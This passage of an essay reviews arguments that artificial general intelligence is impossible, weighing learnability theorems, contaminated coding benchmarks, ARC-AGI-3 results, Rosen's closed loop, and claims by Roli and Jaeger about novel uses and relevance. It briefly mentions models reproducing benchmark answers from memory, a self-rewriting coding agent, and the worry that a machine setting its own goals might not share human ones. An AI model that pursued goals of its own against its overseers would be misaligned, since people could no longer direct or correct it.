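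A cryptographic generator turns a short secret key into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Fortnow also considers models that can quickly calculate the probability of any string and never give a string a probability too close to zero. He proves that the model of this kind that best fits the generator's output treats all strings as almost equally likely. This model gives sensible odds for someone who cannot work out the key, even though it does not contain the generator's rule. Fortnow thinks machine learning succeeds with complex behaviour largely because it uses probabilities in this way, as people do when they do not know the causes of events.

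Whether a learner succeeds also depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern that its design makes easy to learn. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat's ear looks much the same in any corner. No learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but human behaviour is far from an arbitrary problem, since people's sentences mostly follow a grammar and their chess moves follow the rules of chess.

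Children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children start with brains that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and that finding an equally good starting point might be the intractable part. That is possible, but the theorem provides no estimate of how long the search would take. Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved whether human behaviour is learnable in practice, and that engineers may never find a suitable inductive bias.

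Even a repaired proof might not rule out AGI defined by performance. AI-by-Learning requires a program to choose what people would choose, while AlphaGo became stronger than any person by playing moves that people would not have chosen. This limitation matters less for van Rooij and colleagues, whose main concern is that psychologists will mistake AI systems for explanations of the mind. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, criticises AI researchers' history of treating their products as theories of cognition, or even as minds. That criticism could be right even if one of those products were an AGI.

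### Coding tests and leaked answers

Neither argument settles whether learning can succeed, so the evidence from tests matters. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will do badly on tests whose material is new to them. Many well-known tests cannot check this because their questions or answers may have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the hidden option, which they could hardly have done without having seen the questions before.

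Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes the project's own tests. Developers of leading models usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, where the best scores were about 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after auditing 138 of the problems that a strong model often failed to solve and finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the test "Flawed" that September.

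Remembered solutions make a model's score too high, while tests that reject correct code make it too low. The audit covered only problems that the model often failed, so the share it found faulty, 59.4 per cent, does not apply to the whole set.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, has longer and harder problems, and its designers took more care to keep solutions out of training data. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith say the harder problems explain some of the gap. They connect the 23 per cent score with private code, but Scale AI, which built the test, reported it for the public problems. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Leaks may explain part of that rise, since the problems are public, but the original score was clearly not an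 upper limit.

Landgrebe and Smith write that it would be "a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis", because a faulty test cannot show that an ability is absent. They also acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests that resist leaks. They blame unreviewed AI code for high error rates and failures in everyday programming, but describe language models as very effective there when people review the output carefully. Software companies also review code written by people, for much the same reason.

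### Tests with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of how systems deal with novelty. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps the environments it uses for verified scores private. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent.

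In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because the foundation used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information in front of the model during a long task. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one is more relevant to whether a machine can do the task at all, since an AGI could include any software that helps it.

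Both scores count against the prediction that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training data. Landgrebe and Smith's paper is dated a month after Astra's results but does not discuss ARC-AGI-3. They could reply that each environment has fixed rules, as Go does, and that developers can train their models on similar games. That is reasonable, and the foundation itself does not claim that Astra is an AGI. But the reply replaces a claim about all new material with a narrower one about situations whose rules keep changing.

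Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) as evidence that machines fail with new material. In that paper, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles to language models that write out their reasoning, and accuracy collapsed as the puzzles became larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs need at least 1,023 moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number. The puzzle dates from the nineteenth century and its solution is in many programming textbooks, so a failure with more discs has more to do with the length of the solution than with novelty.

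Better evidence for a gap may come from abilities that few tests measure. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it alone. Their examples include memory for particular events, learning throughout life, and awareness of one's own thinking. A doctor's notes, for instance, may record her diagnosis but not the two others she rejected, so a model trained on them gets little information about how she reached her decision. Mineault and colleagues find that both AI tests and large neuroscience datasets concentrate on abilities that machines have already mastered.

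Landgrebe and Smith go further and claim that nobody could ever provide training data for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides most of what people do. Mineault and colleagues instead treat the missing information as measurable and propose a programme for measuring it. Machines can also collect some of it themselves. A robot that practises pouring water can measure how much it spills and adjust its next attempt, even if no person can explain how to pour.

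## The argument that living systems have possibilities no program can list

A robot that practises pouring water uses arms that its makers built and works towards a goal that they chose, whereas a bacterium builds its own parts and looks for food without being told to. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who began publishing on this difference in the 1950s, argued that no program can model a system that produces itself. Later authors have argued that living things also keep finding possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand, and that no program can do the same.

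### Rosen's closed loop

Rosen took from Aristotle the distinction between a product's material cause, which is what it is made from, and its efficient cause, which is what makes it. For a loaf of bread, these are the dough and the baker. In mathematics, if b = f(a), then a is the material cause of b and the function f is its efficient cause.

A cell has to produce its own enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) presents Rosen's account of this as three equations.

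1. Metabolism: B = f(A). The enzymes, f, turn food and energy, A, into the cell's products, B.
2. Repair: f = Φ(B). Enzymes do not last, so a second process, Φ, makes new ones from B.
3. Replication: Φ = B(f). Something also has to make Φ. A new process would need its own maker, which would need another, and so on without end. Rosen avoids this by giving the job to B, which the cell already produces.

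Each of the three makers is therefore the product of another, and only the food and energy come from outside. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation and considered it the defining property of life.

He also claimed to have proved in *Life Itself* (1991) that no Turing machine can model it. He assumed that a computable model has to represent each occurrence of an element as a separate state. B occurs both as a product and as a maker, so the model needs a separate copy for each role. Each copy needs a maker, those makers also need separate copies, and the definition never ends.

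### Programs that produce one another

Mossio and colleagues reply that programmers use circular definitions all the time. They rewrite Rosen's equations in the lambda calculus, the formalism that Church used to define computability, in which the same expression can be a function, an input or a result. If (fA) means the result of applying f to A, the three equations combine into one:

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

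Here f appears on both sides, but a standard tool, the fixed-point operator, turns any such equation into a finite expression for f. B and Φ then follow from f. The result is a program f that outputs a program B, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs f. It may run forever, as many ordinary programs do, but its text is finite.

This solution contains no chemistry, so it shows only that the circular organization is no obstacle. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) goes a little further by describing a simple system of Rosen's type running on a computer. The regress also seems less of a problem once time is included, because each generation of enzymes makes the next, and a simulation can calculate them in that order. Korbak (2023) points out in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time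 and independent of their material. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) have since added time to a later version of Rosen's model.

Some of Rosen's defenders answer that his loop is impredicative and therefore noncomputable. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a group that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative. They add that even impredicative definitions can be computable, citing System F, an impredicative theory that has influenced the design of programming languages.

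According to *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (Briscoe and Dini, 2010), Juan Carlos Letelier and colleagues argue that no Turing machine can simulate self-producing systems, because these systems create new states without limit. But a Turing machine's tape can hold ever longer strings, so the machine and its tape together can also keep entering new states. Letelier and colleagues also cite an early computer model of a self-producing cell, which turned out to depend on an undocumented rule in its code. This showed that the published rules were not enough, but the extra rule was code too, so it is hardly evidence that no program could simulate such a cell.

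A better defence relies on Rosen's distinction between a model and a simulation. Rosen requires a model to have a maker in the computer for each maker in the cell. A Turing machine has only one maker, its head, and no computation builds the head. Mossio and colleagues accept that life is not computable in this sense, but think a computer can still simulate the loop.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) defend a similar position in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm can fully describe how living things produce the conditions for their own existence, not that nobody can simulate living things. This claim would still hold even if a computer correctly predicted everything a bacterium did, so it sets no limit on how well a machine could perform.

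### The uses of a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue for a limit on what programs can do, but accept that a program can express Rosen's loop. They take his point to be that no formal model covers everything an organism might do. One can always extend a model to include a new behaviour, but the extensions never end.

Roli and colleagues' main example is a screwdriver. Its maker meant it for tightening screws, but people also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corner can be used to crack a coconut. They claim that the number of uses is indefinite, though not necessarily infinite, because the uses depend on what people want and what else is available, and both keep changing. One use also does not imply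 another. Someone who knows that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper cannot deduce that it will open a coconut.

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things, as when someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
3. A program can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its makers defined, and with what follows from them.
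4. A program therefore cannot find a truly new use.
5. Organisms can, so they are not Turing machines, and no program can be an AGI.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a box of Lego. The bricks may allow an enormous number of combinations, but the way they fit together determines all of them. A child with sticky tape and a knife can join the bricks at any angle or cut them into new shapes, and nobody can list the results.

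### Whether a program needs the list

Step 4 does not follow from step 2. Nobody can write down every English sentence in advance, but a program with a small grammar can keep producing sentences that nobody has written before. To rule out a program that finds new uses in the same way, Roli and colleagues would need a stronger premise, that no program could list the uses even in unlimited time. They do not prove this premise, and it would not be enough, because a program can find new members of a collection that no program can list. For example, no program can list all the computable functions, but the diagonal procedure that Ammon studied can always add a new one to a program's list.

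A program can even list the movements a robot would need to carry out the uses, without any information about what the movements are for. Suppose a robot arm has six joints, and its program sends each joint one of 100 commands ten times a second. In ten seconds it can carry out 10¹²⁰⁰ different sequences, and a short program could in principle list them all. If the arm can crack a coconut on an engine block within ten seconds, the right sequence is on the list, even if nobody has thought of using an engine block that way. Finding that sequence is intractable for a robot that tries sequences at random, but it is not noncomputable.

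Roli and colleagues conclude that this robot could succeed only by luck. It might bump into the block and record that the corner is hard and sharp, but it would not identify this as more important than the fact that the block slid to the left. If the solution takes several steps, the robot may get no sign of progress until the last step.

This is a problem for random search, but people do not search at random either. Someone who has cracked eggs on the edge of a bowl has a reason to try a coconut on a metal corner. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could derive this use from the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things on such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They object that the use would then already be implicit in those facts. But a robot could learn each fact on a different day, from people who had never thought of combining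 them. Combining them would then be as much a discovery for the robot as for a person who started from the same facts. Mappouras and Rossides' claim that programs cannot create anything new has the same weakness.

### Interaction, learning and self-modification

A Turing machine in its basic form receives all its input at the start and gives its answer when it stops. In *Are Minds Computable?*, Gershenson (2011) argues that this makes it a poor model of a mind, which keeps receiving input and never delivers a final result. He was answering an essay in which Kauffman argued that Turing machines cannot compute minds and looked to quantum mechanics for an alternative. Gershenson thinks that Turing machines lack interaction and that ordinary computers already have it, so AI does not need a new kind of hardware. A phone, for example, accepts new input while its programs run.

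Gershenson concedes that designers usually define the permitted interactions in advance, but he cites machines that respond to events nobody foresaw. One is a four-legged robot by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, which works out a model of its own body from its movements. When it loses part of a leg, it revises the model and finds another way to walk.

Interaction does not make a computer's own processing more powerful than a Turing machine, because a program still calculates each response from the input so far. But it does give the program facts that the programmer never had. Roli and colleagues reply that a robot's sensors can report only in terms that somebody defined. This is true of a camera, whose pixels have a fixed range of values, just as a human eye has a fixed set of light-sensitive cells. But those pixel values can record objects that the camera's designers never imagined.

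Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, while an organism's actions come partly from its own past organization. A reply in the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* points out that language models have such a past in the weights they learned in training, so two models with the same design but different training can answer the same question differently. If the training data counts as input, then everything that ever happened to an organism should count as input too.

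Better evidence comes from artificial life, the attempt to produce lifelike evolution in software. In a system called Avida, digital organisms compete for resources, and some evolve to live off others. But Roli and colleagues observe that such simulations always tend to get stuck at some level of complexity, and never produce anything their starting assumptions did not allow for. This suggests that open-ended evolution is hard to program. The simulations may also get stuck because a small simulated world contains much less to discover than a forest or a city.

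More recent systems search through programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a program, runs the new versions and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Also in 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that rewrites its own code and keeps earlier versions as starting points for further changes. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Both systems found methods that their makers had not listed. Roli and colleagues could call these methods mere combinations, and they could fairly add that people chose what counted as success.

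### Jaeger's account of relevance

Jaeger thinks that choosing what counts as success is the heart of the matter. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) describes three differences between living things and algorithms:

- **Self-production.** An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, and this gives it goals of its own. An algorithm's goals come from the people who write or use it.
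- **Embodiment.** A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, so its "software" and "hardware" produce each other. Engineers design computers to keep the two apart, so that one machine can run any program.
- **A large world.** Organisms face scarce, ambiguous and misleading information, and most of their problems have no exact definition. An algorithm's world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on, where every problem is well defined.

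He derives a regress from the third difference. To search for a solution, a program needs a definite set of options. To define that set, it has to find which features of the situation are relevant. Finding those is another search, which needs its own set of options, and so on. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop this view in *Naturalizing relevance realization* and argue that an agent has to pick out what is relevant before it can apply any rules of inference. Jaeger was still defending the idea in July 2026, in an interview about judgement in organisms and AI on the podcast Brain Inspired.

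Jaeger's own example shows that not every judgement of relevance has to come from an earlier search, so the regress can end. He says that even a bacterium can tell food from poison, thanks to evolved mechanisms. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in short runs, turns at random between them, and makes the runs longer when the concentration of food is rising. Evolution gave it the right receptors, so it never had to work out that food was relevant. A few lines of code can follow the same rule, and a program can get its first judgements of relevance from its designers or its training.

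Jaeger would answer that food matters to the bacterium, while nothing matters to the program. That may be true, but a system can pick out what is relevant without caring about it. A navigation app uses the speed of the cars ahead and not their colour, although it doesn't care when drivers arrive. Relevance is much harder to judge in unfamiliar situations, where machines may well do worse than people, but tests can measure the difference. On ARC-AGI-3, where nobody tells the players the goal, leading models scored almost nothing when the test came out in March 2026, but by September the best one had closed much of the gap with people.

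### Agency and performance

The biological argument thus combines a claim about agency, that programs have no goals of their own, with a claim about performance, that they cannot do some things organisms do. Jaeger's definition of general intelligence covers both agency and performance. He takes its seven parts from the psychologist Herbert Roitblat. Programs can already reason, solve problems and learn, at least to some extent. Jaeger thinks they cannot use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know. He accepts that they outdo people at many well-defined tasks.

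If AGI means a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, the claim about agency does not exclude it. Someone who hires a translator needs a good translation, regardless of the translator's own goals. Some work does require choosing goals, such as deciding which scientific question to study. But a machine given a broad instruction, such as to find a treatment for a disease, can choose narrower goals for itself, and people can judge how well it chooses. The claim about performance would exclude this kind of AGI if it were true, but it rests mainly on the inference that because uses cannot be listed, there are some that no program can find.

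Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a real agent from an algorithm that imitates one. They call it "quite serious" and admit that it might leave their argument without practical importance. They reply that their account of agency explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves. This could justify the account as biology. But if an algorithm behaved indistinguishably from an organism, no observed behaviour would support their conclusion that organisms do things no algorithm can.

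If AGI must have goals that arise from its own need to survive, the claim about agency excludes ordinary software, however well it performs. It is less clear what a machine would need to qualify. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells that follows a simple rule and switches between two patterns in response to outside disturbances. The biologist Francisco Varela and his colleagues offered it as an example of an autonomous system because its own organization determines how it responds. An ordinary computer can run Bittorio, so a program can have autonomy in this abstract sense. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think Bittorio still lacks something that beings with minds have, or are supposed to have, but add that nobody can really say what it is.

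Even on the stricter definition, people might be able to build an AGI from other materials. Jaeger calls true AGI "extremely unlikely" within current AI research and predicts that if anyone creates one, it will come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues suggest building robots out of living cells. They are curious about such machines but apprehensive, because a machine that chose its own goals might not share ours.
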